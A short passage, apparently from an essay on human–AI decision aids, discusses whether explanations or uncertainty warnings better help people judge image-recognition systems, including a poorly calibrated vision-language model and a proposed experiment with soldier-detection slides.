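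In another picture, the vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. Tomsett and colleagues expect an explanation here to be confusing or meaningless, because the system has learned nothing like it. A warning of high uncertainty would be more useful, but it would have to be more reliable than the confidence scores of many current models, such as the compressed vision-language model that was almost completely confident but wrong nearly half the time.

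None of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of information. A researcher could do so with the soldier slides by giving one group the accuracy figures for open ground and shade, and another group a tested explanation of why shade causes errors. Both groups should do about equally well on slides showing open ground or shade. Slides of a third kind that neither group had been told about, such as burnt ground, would be more revealing, because only the second group would have any basis for deciding whether to follow the aid.
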